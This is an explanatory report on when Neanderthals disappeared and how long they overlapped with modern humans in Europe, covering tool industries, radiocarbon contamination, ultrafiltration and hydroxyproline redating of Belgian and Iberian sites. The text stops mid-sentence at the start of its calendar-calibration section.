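# When Neanderthals disappeared and how long they overlapped with modern humans

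## Background: the two populations, their tools, and radiocarbon dating

Neanderthals were a heavily built, large-brained human population that lived by hunting from Spain to Siberia. They appear in the fossil record about 250,000 years ago and disappear from it about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*, the species of everyone alive today) came out of Africa, entered Europe while Neanderthals still lived there, and replaced them across the continent between roughly 50,000 and 39,000 years ago.

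The estimate that Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago is fairly new. Vergano (2014), in *Neanderthals Died Out 10,000 Years Earlier Than Thought*, reported it for National Geographic as a revision of a long-standing belief that the last Neanderthals survived until about 30,000 years ago. The difference matters because sharing Europe for ten thousand years or more would have given the two populations time for slow competition, borrowed habits and repeated interbreeding, while an overlap of a few centuries would make the replacement look much more abrupt.

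Zilhão and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Site Formation and Assemblage Integrity*, date the start of the replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans to about 47,500 years ago, when Neanderthals lived all over Europe and made one broad family of stone tools. They date its end to about 37,500 years ago, when modern humans lived all over Europe and made a different family of tools. The period between is less clear. It includes several regional styles of toolmaking, and archaeologists have argued for decades about which of the two populations was responsible for some of them.

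### Tools as a stand-in for people

Human bones from this period are rare. Excavators have found none with most of the in-between tool styles, and *Direct evidence that late Neanderthal occupation precedes a technological shift* (2022) notes that only a few human remains from between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago have been found in Italy. Worked stone survives far better, and a cave can hold thousands of flakes without a single human tooth. Archaeologists therefore sort stone tools into recurring styles of manufacture, called industries, and use each industry as a marker of the people who made it. Five industries are relevant to this report.

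The Mousterian is the stone tool industry of the European Neanderthals. Its makers worked mainly with flakes, many of them struck by the Levallois method, in which the knapper first shapes a block of stone so that a single blow detaches a flake of the intended form. *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo* (2025), a study of two late Mousterian sites, reports that Neanderthals are so far the only people whose remains have been found with late Mousterian tools in Italy.

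The Châtelperronian is found in France and northern Spain. Its best-known tool is a point with one edge blunted by steep chipping. At the Grotte du Renne, a cave at Arcy-sur-Cure in France, its layers also contain bone tools and personal ornaments. According to *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014), many specialists, though not all, attribute the Châtelperronian to late Neanderthals.

The Uluzzian is found in peninsular Italy and southern Greece. *The Middle-to-Upper Paleolithic transition occupations from Cova Foradada (Calafell, NE Iberia)* (2019) describes Uluzzian assemblages as made up largely of flakes, with the lunate as their distinctive tool, a small crescent-shaped piece usually smaller than a Châtelperronian point. Most archaeologists now attribute the Uluzzian to early modern humans, chiefly because of two milk teeth from Grotta del Cavallo in southern Italy.

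The Protoaurignacian and the Aurignacian belong to the modern humans who settled Europe permanently from about 42,000 years ago. They struck long, narrow blades and smaller bladelets, and regularly made bone tools and ornaments. In France and northern Spain, the Protoaurignacian appears to replace the Châtelperronian (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022, *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*). The most complete Italian sequences run from Mousterian to Uluzzian to Protoaurignacian or Aurignacian.

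So a date for "the last Neanderthals" is usually a date for the last Mousterian layers. *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (Higham, Douka and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest dating project of this kind, with 196 radiocarbon measurements on material from 40 sites between Spain and Russia. Most of the samples came from prey such as deer, bison and mammoth, and few were Neanderthal bones. The team chose bones with cut marks from stone tools because, as Higham told Vergano, "We wanted ones we were sure they had handled." Erik Trinkaus, a paleontologist at Washington University in St. Louis, objected that some samples did not come from Neanderthal layers. Rachel Wood, one of Higham's co-authors, answered that the dates now get older from the top of a site to the bottom, as they should, whereas ten years earlier they were often jumbled.

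Even a reliable date for a layer does not show which population occupied it. One fossil in one layer cannot show that a single species made a tool industry everywhere it is found. Villa and colleagues (2018) argue in *From Neandertals to modern humans* that tool style alone cannot identify the makers either, because both populations could invent or adopt techniques. The Mousterian in Europe is firmly linked to Neanderthals. The link is weaker for the Châtelperronian and the Uluzzian, so estimates of the overlap that rely on either industry are less certain.

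### How radiocarbon dating works

Carbon-14 is a rare, radioactive form of carbon. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, produce it from nitrogen in the upper atmosphere. It combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, which plants absorb in photosynthesis, and animals take it in by eating plants or other animals. A living body keeps renewing its carbon, so its share of carbon-14 stays close to the share in the air. After death the renewal stops, but the carbon-14 already in the bone continues to decay. *Extended dilation of the radiocarbon time scale* (Bard, Heaton and colleagues, 2020) gives its half-life as 5,700 ± 30 years. Ordinary carbon-12 does not decay, so the ratio of carbon-14 to carbon-12 falls at a known rate.

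Willard Libby, a chemist at the University of Chicago, turned this into a dating method in the late 1940s. Early on, it was unclear whether the starting level of carbon-14 differed from place to place. Libby's student Ernest Anderson found essentially the same level in organic material from nearly pole to pole, according to the University of Chicago's *What is carbon-14 dating?* The group then tested the method on objects of known age, including part of a funeral ship from the tomb of the Egyptian king Sesostris III. Libby's laboratory detected carbon-14 by its decays, which required 10 to 100 grams of material. Accelerator mass spectrometry, a technique from the 1970s, counts the atoms directly and needs only 20 to 50 milligrams. The smaller sample size helps with Neanderthal sites, where a curator may be willing to give up a sliver of bone but not a whole one.

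The age comes from one measured number, F, the sample's carbon-14 level as a fraction of a fixed modern standard. (The standard corresponds to a little over one atom of carbon-14 per trillion atoms of carbon-12.) Radioactive decay removes the same proportion of the remaining atoms every year, so after t years

F = e^(−t/8033)

and, solving for t,

t = −8033 × ln F

which is the form that Reimer, Brown and Reimer (2004), in *Reporting and Calibration of Post-Bomb 14C Data*, use. The constant 8,033 is the average lifetime of a carbon-14 atom in years, equal to the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2. It rests on Libby's half-life of 5,568 years, which is 2 to 3 percent too short. The radiocarbon laboratory at the University of Alaska explains that the profession keeps the old value on purpose, so that results from different decades remain comparable. The later conversion to calendar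 years takes care of the error.

A late Neanderthal bone has little carbon-14 left to measure, as the table shows by applying the formula to different ages. The last column starts from the rate for a present-day sample, about 250 counts of carbon-14 per second, and scales it down for each age. That rate comes from *Radiocarbon Data and Calculations* (2020), a guide by the radiocarbon laboratory at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts.

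| Radiocarbon age (years) | F, as a percentage of modern | Counts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 250 |
| 5,568 | 50 | 125 |
| 30,000 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 40,000 | 0.69 | 1.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

A sample 40,000 radiocarbon years old retains about 0.7 percent of its original carbon-14, so its age is harder to measure precisely. The relative counting error is one divided by the square root of the number of counts, so reducing the error to 1 percent, or about 80 years, takes 10,000 counts. A modern sample produces that many in 40 seconds, while a sample 40,000 radiocarbon years old needs more than an hour and a half.

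Accuracy is the harder problem. F drops by only 0.08 percentage points between 40,000 and 41,000 radiocarbon years. Between 30,000 and 40,000, the old and new dates for the last Neanderthals, it drops by only 1.7 percentage points, and a small amount of younger carbon from soil, glue or handling can add that much.

The same arithmetic limits how far back the method can reach. Laboratories regularly prepare and measure "blanks", material old enough to have lost all its carbon-14, but they always detect some because handling and chemistry add a trace. At WHOI, the typical blank for organic samples has an apparent age of 48,000 years. When a sample contains less carbon-14 than its blank, the laboratory can report only that the sample is older than the blank's apparent age. An accelerator could in principle date samples back to about 60,000 years, but the practical limit for bone is about 50,000.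 Neanderthals disappeared within the range of radiocarbon dating, but in the part of that range where the method works least well.

### Radiocarbon years and calendar years

The formula gives a radiocarbon age, which laboratories write as "BP", or "before present", with the present fixed at 1950. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, but the formula uses the 1950 level for every period, and for most of the past 55,000 years radiocarbon ages are younger than the true ones. Researchers correct for this by calibration, comparing the measured age with a curve built from samples whose calendar age they know independently, such as tree rings and stalagmites. The current curve for the Northern Hemisphere is IntCal20. Researchers label corrected ages "cal BP", for calibrated years before 1950.

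Radiocarbon and calendar dates differ by thousands of years in the period this report covers. Mellars (2006), an archaeologist at Cambridge, placed the main spread of modern humans through Europe and western Asia between about 45,000 and 35,000 BP in radiocarbon years, or between about 47,000 and 41,000 on the calibration then available. The same spread therefore lasts about 10,000 years on the first scale and about 6,000 on the second. An overlap calculated from a Neanderthal date in BP and a modern human date in cal BP is meaningless. The end date from Higham and colleagues for the Mousterian, 41,030 to 39,260 cal BP, is in calendar years.

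### Other clocks

Several methods that do not depend on carbon serve as checks on radiocarbon dates. Luminescence dating measures the energy that mineral grains in sediment store from natural radiation while they are buried. In the laboratory, a beam of light releases this energy as a faint glow, which is brighter the longer the grains were buried. Science Meets Religion's *How reliable is radiocarbon dating?* (2022) gives the method a range from about 300 to over 100,000 years. Uranium-thorium dating works on stalagmites, corals and the mineral crusts on cave walls and floors. These take in uranium but almost no thorium when they form, so their age can be calculated from the thorium that has built up since then.

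Volcanic ash also helps with dating, because a large eruption leaves the same layer at many sites at once. Geologists have dated an eruption near Naples to about 39,280 years ago, and its ash spread over much of southern and eastern Europe. Villa and Roebroeks observe that this ash lies above Protoaurignacian layers at Italian sites. The people who left those layers were therefore in Italy before the eruption, whatever the radiocarbon dates.

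Uranium-series and luminescence dating can overturn a radiocarbon date. Burnt bone from one layer of Gruta da Oliveira, a cave in Portugal, gave radiocarbon ages of 35,600 to 38,600 years, which would make its occupants some of the last Neanderthals. *Revisiting the Middle and Upper Palaeolithic archaeology of Gruta do Caldeirão* (2021) reports that the other two methods have since dated the layer to a warm phase roughly 80,000 years ago, about twice the radiocarbon age.

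Radiocarbon is still the main tool because it can directly date the bones and charcoal that people left behind, and its errors are usually smaller than those of other methods. In *Back to the future*, Talamo, Kromer and colleagues (2023) complain that newer methods, such as luminescence, have often widened the uncertainty about this period instead of narrowing it as intended.

### The belief in late survival

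From the late 1980s, many archaeologists regarded central and southern Iberia as a refuge where Neanderthals survived long after modern humans had settled the north of the peninsula. *A context for the last Neandertals of interior Iberia* (2017) reviews versions of this idea. Some researchers proposed that Neanderthals survived south of the Ebro basin until at least 36,700 to 34,500 cal BP, and others that they survived in the far south until 32,000 to 28,000 cal BP.

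The best-known case was Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar. Clive Finlayson of the Gibraltar Museum and colleagues dated burned wood found among Neanderthal stone tools there, and in 2006 they announced that Neanderthals had used the cave from 32,000 to 24,000 years ago. Science News' *Neandertal debate goes south* reported the team's conclusion that the extinction had been surprisingly gradual, at least near the Mediterranean. Central Europe seemed to have late survivors too. In 1998 a laboratory had dated two Neanderthal fossils from Vindija Cave in Croatia to between 28,000 and 29,000 years ago. By 2006, according to WashU's *Redating of the latest Neandertals in Europe*, a second dating had put them at 32,000 to 33,000 years old, "and perhaps slightly older".

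The figures for Gorham's Cave and Vindija are radiocarbon ages. Converted to calendar years, the same measurements give ages several thousand years older, so part of the shift from 30,000 to 40,000 years is a change of units, and the rest came from new measurements.

If Neanderthals survived late, the length of their overlap with modern humans depended on when modern humans arrived, and earlier researchers disagreed about that date. Those who dated the arrival in western Europe to 32,000 years ago and the Neanderthals' extinction to 30,000 years ago inferred only about 2,000 years of coexistence. An arrival 40,000 or more years ago implied a much longer overlap. In 2006, the archaeology news site Stone Pages described the received view as one in which the two populations could have competed and mingled in western Europe for at least 12,000 years. In Iberia, the Protoaurignacian reached the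 north about 42,000 cal BP. If Neanderthals lasted in the far south until 32,000 to 28,000 cal BP, the two populations lived at opposite ends of the peninsula for 10,000 to 14,000 years.

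## How younger carbon distorts old bone, and how it is removed

The measurements that moved the date of the last Neanderthals back towards 40,000 years ago differ from earlier measurements mainly in how thoroughly the laboratory removed younger carbon from the sample before dating it.

### The contamination sum

Suppose that a fraction c of the carbon in a sample is modern and the rest is original. Modern carbon has F = 1 by definition, so the accelerator measures the mixture

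F(measured) = (1 − c) × F(true) + c

A bone with a true radiocarbon age of 40,000 years has F = 0.00688. If 1 percent of its carbon is modern, the measured F is 0.99 × 0.00688 + 0.01, or 0.0168, which gives an age of about 32,800 years, 7,200 years too young. The table shows the same calculation for other ages.

| True radiocarbon age | Measured age with 0.1% modern carbon | Measured age with 1% modern carbon |
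|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,980 | 9,800 |
| 30,000 | 29,700 | 27,200 |
| 40,000 | 38,900 | 32,800 |
| 45,000 | 43,100 | 34,500 |
| 50,000 | 46,700 | 35,600 |
| No carbon-14 left | 55,500 | 37,000 |

In the last column, bones 40,000 and 45,000 years old give measured ages only 1,700 years apart. With 1 percent modern carbon, no bone can give an age above 37,000 years, however old it is. A cluster of Neanderthal dates in the low to middle 30,000s could therefore come from late survivors or from much older bones containing about 1 percent modern carbon. The quoted error does not reveal the contamination, because a contaminated sample has more carbon-14 to count, which if anything makes the error smaller.

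Carbon that is too old does far less harm. Adding 1 percent of fossil carbon, from a petroleum-based solvent for instance, multiplies F by 0.99 and makes a sample of any age look about 80 years older. Because modern carbon distorts these dates so much more, archaeologists who have two dates for the same Palaeolithic bone usually trust the older one. *Here we go again* (Talamo, Fewlass and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.1 percent as the most modern carbon that a laboratory should tolerate. The graphite pellet that Oxford's accelerator measures weighs about 1.7 milligrams, so the limit is less than 2 micrograms of modern carbon.

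Contaminants from soil are often thousands of years old, and it takes more of them than of modern carbon to cause the same dating error. About 3.5 percent of carbon that is 10,000 years old shifts the date of a 40,000-year-old bone as far as 1 percent of modern carbon does.

### From bone to gelatin

Bone contains carbon in its mineral and in its protein. Laboratories avoid dating the mineral because it takes up carbonate during burial. Higham, Jacobi and Bronk Ramsey (2006) write in *AMS Radiocarbon Dating of Ancient Bone Using Ultrafiltration* that this carbonate could not yet be separated from the original. Laboratories therefore date collagen, the protein that makes up about 90 percent of the organic part of bone. A collagen molecule consists of three chains of about 1,000 amino acids each, wound together like the strands of a rope. Each chain weighs about 95 to 100 kilodaltons (kDa).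 A kilodalton is roughly the mass of a thousand hydrogen atoms.

Most laboratories extract collagen using a version of the method Longin published in 1971. In the version that Talamo, Fewlass and colleagues use for dating, a technician cleans the bone's outer surface and takes a sample of about half a gram. Dilute hydrochloric acid at refrigerator temperature dissolves the mineral, which takes several hours for powder and days or weeks for a solid piece. This step is complete when the bone stops giving off bubbles of carbon dioxide. Half an hour in weak sodium hydroxide then removes humic acids, brown compounds from decayed plants that seep into bone from the soil. After another short acid bath, the remaining solid spends 20 hours in slightly acidic water at 75 °C. The heat unwinds collagen's three chains, and the collagen dissolves as gelatin. A coarse filter then catches the insoluble dirt.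 The laboratory freeze-dries the gelatin, burns it, turns the carbon dioxide into graphite and puts it in the accelerator.

Small choices in preparing the bone affect how much collagen survives. Using the same protocol on a mammoth bone, Talamo and colleagues recovered collagen equal to 7.2 percent of the sample's weight from a solid piece, but an average of only 3.6 percent from powder.

The product also contains proteins other than collagen, and humic compounds that have bonded chemically to the collagen can pass through every step with it. These impurities may not matter in a well-preserved bone, but in a bone where collagen is only 1 or 2 percent of the weight, the same amount makes up a larger share of the sample.

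### Ultrafiltration

In 1988, Brown and colleagues proposed sorting the gelatin by molecular size, and the Oxford Radiocarbon Accelerator Unit made this a routine step in 2000. A centrifuge drives the gelatin solution against a membrane that lets through molecules lighter than about 30 kDa. Intact collagen chains weigh three times that much, so they stay above the membrane, and the laboratory dates them. Salts, amino acids from the soil, small bacterial remains and broken pieces of collagen pass through, and the laboratory discards them. This removes some genuine collagen too, which is one reason some laboratories have not adopted the method.

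Oxford normally discards the light fraction of a bone sample, but it once dated that fraction from a woolly rhinoceros bone from Pin Hole, a cave in Derbyshire. The result was 49,000 ± 800 radiocarbon years. Three dates on the heavy fraction of the same bone were 50,200 ± 1,400, 53,400 ± 1,700 and more than 51,400. The light fraction thus looks slightly younger, as it would if it were mostly degraded collagen with a trace of contamination.

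The dates of other bones changed much more. A bison bone from Windy Knoll, also in Derbyshire, belongs to a group of animals that uranium-series dating at another English site places well beyond the range of radiocarbon dating. Oxford's earlier method dated the bone to 37,300 ± 1,100 years, while ultrafiltration gave "older than 51,700". Slightly under 1 percent of modern carbon would explain the younger date. The date for a hyena tooth from Robin Hood Cave went from 22,880 to more than 52,800. A bone or antler point from the Hyaena Den in Somerset, of a type that suggested early modern humans, went from 24,600 to 31,550, which fits the type. But the date for a human thigh bone from Kostenki in Russia hardly changed, going from 32,600 ± 1,100 to 32,070 ± 190. Higham and colleagues conclude that large shifts occur mainly in bones that have little collagen or are obviously contaminated, and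 that plain gelatin is adequate for well-preserved bone.

Some of the improvement in these comparisons may come from dropping a resin column rather than from the filter. Until 2000, Oxford purified much of its gelatin on a column of synthetic resin, and it stopped using the column partly because resin might leak into the samples.

The filter can contaminate the sample too. Manufacturers coat the membrane with glycerol to keep it flexible, and Oxford found that the recommended cleaning left some of it behind. The glycerol had a radiocarbon age of more than 35,000 years, so it made bones with a low collagen yield look 100 to 300 years too old. That error is serious for a medieval skeleton but minor for a Neanderthal. Hüls, Grootes and Nadeau (2007) tested two types of filter and several ways of cleaning them in *How clean is ultrafiltration cleaning of bone collagen*, and noted that most of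 the glycerol ends up in the liquid that passes through. Laboratories now wash the filters repeatedly, including an hour in an ultrasonic bath. They also check the result on bones of known age, as Brock, Ramsey and Higham did at Oxford in *Quality assurance of ultrafiltered bone dating*. Oxford's reference bones include pig ribs from the *Mary Rose*, a warship that sank in 1545, and Alaskan bison more than 60,000 years old.

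Laboratories screen each bone before dating it. A cheap first test measures the nitrogen in a small sample of whole bone, because nitrogen in bone comes mostly from protein. *Reliability of Nitrogen Content (%N) and Carbon:Nitrogen Atomic Ratios (C:N)*, by Brock, Wood and colleagues, cites nitrogen content as the most reliable sign of surviving collagen. After extraction, the collagen should amount to at least 1 percent of the bone's starting weight. Three hyena teeth with earlier dates of about 23,000 to 29,300 years yielded no collagen when the Oxford laboratory tried again, and it advised archaeologists to disregard the old results.

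The other standard check is the ratio of carbon to nitrogen atoms (C:N), which is between 2.9 and 3.6 in good collagen. Most contaminants are rich in carbon and raise the ratio. The check can detect heavy contamination but is too coarse for the amounts in the table above. If a sample with a ratio of 3.20 gains 1 percent of carbon and no nitrogen, its ratio rises only to 3.23, so a date that is 7,000 years wrong can pass.

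The filter also does not remove large contaminants. Humic compounds bonded to collagen chains stay above the membrane with the collagen, and filtering may even concentrate these contaminants.

### Charcoal

Charcoal contains no single substance, like collagen in bone, that chemists can isolate. The standard treatment washes it in acid, then alkali, then acid again, but often leaves humic material in the pores. For old samples, some laboratories use a harsher method called ABOx-SC (acid-base-oxidation with stepped combustion). After washing the charcoal in acid and alkali, they leave it for most of a day in a hot solution of potassium dichromate and sulfuric acid, which attacks nearly all organic matter except the most thoroughly charred carbon. They then heat the remainder in stages, discard the gas that comes off first and date only the carbon that burns at the highest temperature. The treatment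 destroys much of the sample, and small or badly preserved pieces may dissolve completely.

Four charcoal dates from a Châtelperronian layer at Cova Foradada in northeastern Spain suggest that pretreatment can affect a sample's measured age. Three agree, falling between 41,450 and 36,900 cal BP, and the fourth is younger, at 36,750 to 35,750 cal BP. In *The intrusive nature of the Châtelperronian in the Iberian Peninsula*, Rios-Garaizar, Iriarte and colleagues (2022) regard the fourth as probably an artifact of how the laboratory treated the charcoal. The late dates from Gorham's Cave also came from charcoal, so better methods for bone could not test them directly.

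### Redating southern Iberia

The idea of a southern refuge depended heavily on radiocarbon, which supplied two-thirds of the relevant dates south of the Ebro. In *Radiocarbon dating casts doubt on the late chronology*, Wood, Barroso-Ruiz and colleagues (2013) set out to test the dates at 11 southern sites from the time of the last Neanderthals and the first modern humans. Heat and moisture break down collagen, and only two of the sites had material the team could date reliably.

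Jarama VI is a rock shelter in central Spain with Mousterian tools, and Zafarraya is a cave in southern Spain with Neanderthal fossils. Earlier radiocarbon dates had put the Neanderthal layers at both sites at less than 42,000 cal BP. Ultrafiltered collagen from animal bones gave ages at least 10,000 radiocarbon years older, close to the limit of the method or beyond it, which removed the evidence for late Neanderthals at these two sites. A shift that large is expected if very old bone contains around 1 percent modern carbon.

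The result is weaker for the other nine sites. They had no datable collagen, so the study removed support for late survival there without showing that Neanderthals had left early. Wood and colleagues nevertheless proposed treating every radiocarbon date from the region as wrong unless the laboratory had used rigorous pretreatment. According to *A context for the last Neandertals of interior Iberia*, they also questioned the dates from Gorham's Cave, Carihuela, Gruta da Oliveira and Sima de las Palomas. They accepted one possible late site, Cueva Antón in Murcia. Zilhão, Anesin and colleagues (2017) have since argued for late survival in Murcia in *Precise dating of the Middle-to-Upper Paleolithic transition in Murcia (Spain)*.

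### Dating a single amino acid

Ultrafiltration separates molecules by size, so it cannot remove a contaminant attached to a collagen chain. Hydroxyproline dating avoids this problem by dating a single amino acid that, in mammals, occurs almost only in collagen. The laboratory extracts collagen in the usual way, breaks it down into separate amino acids and pumps the mixture through a column (liquid chromatography). The amino acids leave the column at different times, so the chemist can collect the hydroxyproline alone, burn it and date it. This excludes humic acids, bacterial proteins, waxes and synthetic varnishes, even if they were bonded to the collagen.

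Pure hydroxyproline has five carbon atoms for each nitrogen atom, so its C:N ratio should be 5.0, and laboratories accept 4.9 to 5.1. This range is much narrower than the one for collagen, but a sample with 1 percent added carbon would still pass, because its ratio would rise only to 5.05. Confidence in the method therefore comes mainly from the separation itself.

Dating hydroxyproline alone has two weaknesses. First, the errors are usually much larger than for whole collagen. Hydroxyproline is only about a tenth of collagen, so there is less carbon to measure, and the column used to separate it adds a little carbon of its own, which the laboratory has to correct for. Second, the method can't remove contamination from animal glue, which is boiled-down collagen, because the hydroxyproline in the glue is chemically identical to that in the bone.

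### Spy, Engis and Fonds-de-Forêt

Both weaknesses appeared in Belgium. Spy Cave yielded the partial skeletons of two adult Neanderthals in 1886. Earlier dates on Spy bones ranged from about 42,000 to 28,000 cal BP, which put the Spy Neanderthals among the last in northwestern Europe. *Reevaluating the timing of Neanderthal disappearance in Northwest Europe* (Devièse, Abrams and colleagues, 2021) redated four specimens from Spy by the hydroxyproline method. It also dated a tooth of the Neanderthal child from Engis, found in the winter of 1829 to 1830, and a thigh bone from Fonds-de-Forêt. All ages in this table are in radiocarbon years.

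| Specimen | Earlier dates on collagen | Hydroxyproline dates |
|---|---|---|
| Spy, vertebra | 36,250 ± 500 | 41,600 ± 2,400 |
| Spy, child's milk incisor | 33,950 ± 550; 33,450 ± 600 | 41,700 ± 2,300 |
| Spy, molar | 34,650 ± 600 | 41,500 ± 1,800 |
| Spy, upper jaw around that molar | 35,810 +260/−240 | 37,700 ± 2,200 |
| Spy, shoulder blade | 23,880 ± 240; 24,730 ± 240; 31,810 ± 250 | 33,700 ± 550 (rejected) |
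| Engis, child | 26,820 ± 340; 27,670 ± 140; 30,460 ± 210 (all on the skull) | 39,900 ± 1,700 (on a milk molar) |
| Fonds-de-Forêt, thigh bone | – | 38,800 ± 900; 39,500 ± 1,100 |

Every new date is older than the earlier ones. For the incisor and the molar, the difference is more than three times the combined error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But for the vertebra it is only a little over twice the error, and for the jaw it is smaller than the error. If the incisor is really about 41,700 radiocarbon years old, 0.9 percent of modern carbon would explain its earlier date of 33,950. No one had glued or varnished the incisor, the molar or the vertebra, so the younger carbon in them probably came from the soil.

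The shoulder blade still dated suspiciously young after the new treatment. It came from the original excavation, and nineteenth-century curators often strengthened fragile bones with animal glue, so Devièse and colleagues tested it for DNA. They found no ancient human or Neanderthal DNA in powder drilled from the surface and from deeper in the bone. Between 9.7 and 12.8 percent of the mitochondrial fragments came from the cattle family, and the rest from modern humans, presumably people who had handled the bone.

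The condition of the DNA fragments showed that they were recent. In old DNA, the chemical letter cytosine decays so that sequencing machines read it as another letter, thymine, particularly near the ends of fragments. Fewer than 2.7 percent of the fragments from the shoulder blade had this damage. Blank samples processed the same way contained no cattle DNA, which rules out accidental contamination in the laboratory. The team concluded that someone had soaked the bone in cattle glue and that all four of its dates are too young. If the bone's true age is near 41,000 years, glue supplied roughly 4.5 percent of the carbon in the sample that gave 23,880 years.

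The thigh bone from Fonds-de-Forêt had a suspicious shine, and chemical analysis found paraffin wax and an acrylic resin from two unrecorded treatments. Hydroxyproline dating can remove both. DNA tests found no animal DNA and more than 150,000 fragments of human-type mitochondrial DNA, about 95 percent of which could be assigned to Neanderthals. Two separate preparations of the bone also gave matching ages, so its dates are the most secure of the group. To avoid possible glue in the Engis child's skull, the team sampled a tooth instead.

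A statistical model of the hydroxyproline dates puts the disappearance of Neanderthals from northwestern Europe between 44,200 and 40,600 cal BP, at 95 percent probability. The earlier estimate for Spy was 41,210 to 37,830 cal BP. The middle of the new range is almost 3,000 years earlier, but the range is slightly wider, at 3,600 years compared with 3,380. The model covers only three caves. It omits six other Belgian sites with Neanderthal remains because their fossils are clearly too old, have no direct date or were dated by other methods.

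### The argument over Spy's layers

Philip Van Peer, an archaeologist at KU Leuven, objected that the conclusion was premature. In *The stratigraphic context of Spy Cave and the timing of Neanderthal disappearance*, Van Peer (2021) pointed out that every dated piece except the shoulder blade was found on the slope in front of the cave, long after the discoveries of 1885 and 1886, and probably came from the waste of earlier digs. The original skeletons had at least some recorded position in the layers, and Van Peer argued that researchers should consider this evidence when they interpret the dates. The new method had also dated only one of the two skeletons, Spy I. The shoulder blade, whose younger date the team had rejected, may belong to the other, Spy II.

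Devièse, Abrams and colleagues, in *Reply to Van Peer*, answered that a bone's date does not depend on when it was found. The jaw fragment from the slope fits onto a piece of jaw from the 1886 excavation, so they come from the same person. They rejected the shoulder blade because DNA tests had found cattle glue in it, which makes its hydroxyproline date too young as well. They also argued that the deposit Van Peer attributed to erosion was backfill from an earlier dig, and that published descriptions of the layers differ too much to settle the question.

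The reply is right about the shoulder blade, since a bone full of recent collagen is not evidence of late survival, but it doesn't provide a reliable date for Spy II. Whole-collagen dates on a tooth from each adult suggest that the two lived at about the same time, but hydroxyproline dates for both would require new samples. Devièse and colleagues also accept that younger Neanderthal fossils could be found in the region and overturn their result.

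*Investigating the co-occurrence of Neanderthals and modern humans in Belgium* (Abrams, Devièse and colleagues, 2024) reports dates for bone tools, which record human activity directly and are more numerous than fossils. The results first appeared in Abrams's doctoral thesis at Leiden, *Close encounters of the third kind?* (2023). Most of the tools are retouchers, pieces of bone used to sharpen stone tools. Many had lain unnoticed among animal bones, so no curator had treated them.

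On ultrafiltered collagen, the youngest Mousterian tools dated to 42,300 to 39,900 cal BP and the oldest possibly Aurignacian one to about 41,700 to 39,300, so both populations could have been in Belgium at once. The hydroxyproline dates put the end of the Mousterian at 45,900 to 42,900 cal BP and the earliest Aurignacian at 42,100 to 40,300. These ranges are at least 800 years apart, so there was probably a gap rather than an overlap. Better cleaning does not automatically shorten an overlap, because it can also make modern human dates older. The early Aurignacian point from Spy, for example, went from 38,100–36,500 to 42,100–40,300 cal BP.

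Not every tool's date changed; at Trou Al'Wesse the two methods agree within their large errors. One bone from Scladina Cave gave an abnormally young hydroxyproline age on the first attempt. Abrams suspects that the sample was contaminated during or after its conversion to graphite, too late for purification to remove the contaminant.

### Small errors or pure samples

In *Back to the future*, Talamo and colleagues argue that hydroxyproline dates are too imprecise to settle when Neanderthals disappeared or met modern humans. The date on the Spy incisor, for example, has an error of ± 2,300 years, so its 95 percent range spans more than 9,000 radiocarbon years, several times longer than most estimates of the overlap. They would be cautious about any date on human bone from this period with an error above 500 years.

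The main example compares Fonds-de-Forêt, in Belgium, with Bacho Kiro, a cave in Bulgaria with some of the earliest modern human fossils in Europe. The Neanderthal thigh bone from Fonds-de-Forêt has a dating error of ± 1,100 years, and its calibrated range at 68 percent probability is 1,730 years wide. The dates of two modern humans from Bacho Kiro, with errors of ± 380 and ± 420 years, fall inside that range. The dates are therefore too imprecise to tell whether this Neanderthal lived before, during or after the lifetimes of those two people, or whether it lived in a cold phase or the warmer one that followed. The second question matters for explanations that attribute the extinction to climate.

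The alternative is to improve ordinary collagen dates. A laboratory chooses thick, well-preserved bones, extracts and ultrafilters the collagen carefully, and measures it on a newer accelerator with a low and stable background. At Bacho Kiro this produced more than 20 dates for a single layer, most with errors between 210 and 320 years. Results from Vindija suggest that such dates can be as accurate as hydroxyproline dates. A Neanderthal bone there gave 44,300 ± 1,200 by hydroxyproline, and two others gave 44,500 ± 600 and 44,450 ± 550 by ultrafiltration. The ages agree to within 200 years, but the calibrated range is about 5,200 years wide for the hydroxyproline date and about 2,400 for each of the other two. All three are more than 10,000 radiocarbon years older than the Vindija dates of 1998 and 2006.

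The example is encouraging but limited, because the measurements come from three different bones, and from a cave where collagen survived well. At Spy, the earlier date for the vertebra was also an ultrafiltered one with an error of 500 years, but it was probably about 5,000 years too young. The shoulder blade's date of 31,810 ± 250 was even more precise, and badly wrong. Repeating a contaminated measurement only makes the wrong date look more certain. A large random error, by contrast, is visible in the published range, and further measurements can reduce it. For example, the four retouchers from Trou du Diable have statistically indistinguishable hydroxyproline ages, which average 42,028 ± 765.

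Talamo and colleagues reach their finer comparisons partly by using 68 percent ranges, which they acknowledge miss the true age about one time in three. They recommend dating hydroxyproline in bones heavily contaminated with glue, which is right for synthetic glues but not for the animal glue that contaminated the shoulder blade.

Supporters of hydroxyproline dating also claim too much. In the University of Oxford's *Neanderthals disappeared from North West Europe earlier than thought* (2021), Devièse calls the method "the only means" of decontaminating these key fossils and confirming that they are clean. Results from Kostenki and Vindija suggest that good bone can give sound dates without it, but good bone is hard to recognise in advance. Abrams notes that no standard measurement reliably shows when a collagen date is wrong, and nobody noticed a problem when the retouchers from Trou du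 Diable were ultrafiltered. Abrams therefore proposes dating some objects from each site by both methods. Where the results agree, researchers can use the collagen dates, which have smaller errors, for fine timing. Where they disagree, the hydroxyproline date is the safer guide, despite its larger error.

Few European sites have had that test. The 2014 project by Higham and colleagues relied largely on ultrafiltered bone to date the Neanderthals' disappearance from Europe. If some of those samples still contained younger carbon, as the Belgian ones did, Neanderthals disappeared earlier than the project estimated.

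## Converting radiocarbon years to calendar years

The radiocarbon age of a late Neanderthal bone is thousands of years too young, even if the bone is uncontaminated. The error is smaller for bones from when modern humans first reached Europe than for bones from when the last Neanderthals died, so correcting it changes the length of the overlap as well as the dates.

### Why the formula gives the wrong age

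Suppose an animal died T calendar years ago, when the air held A times the modern level of carbon-14. Its bone now has

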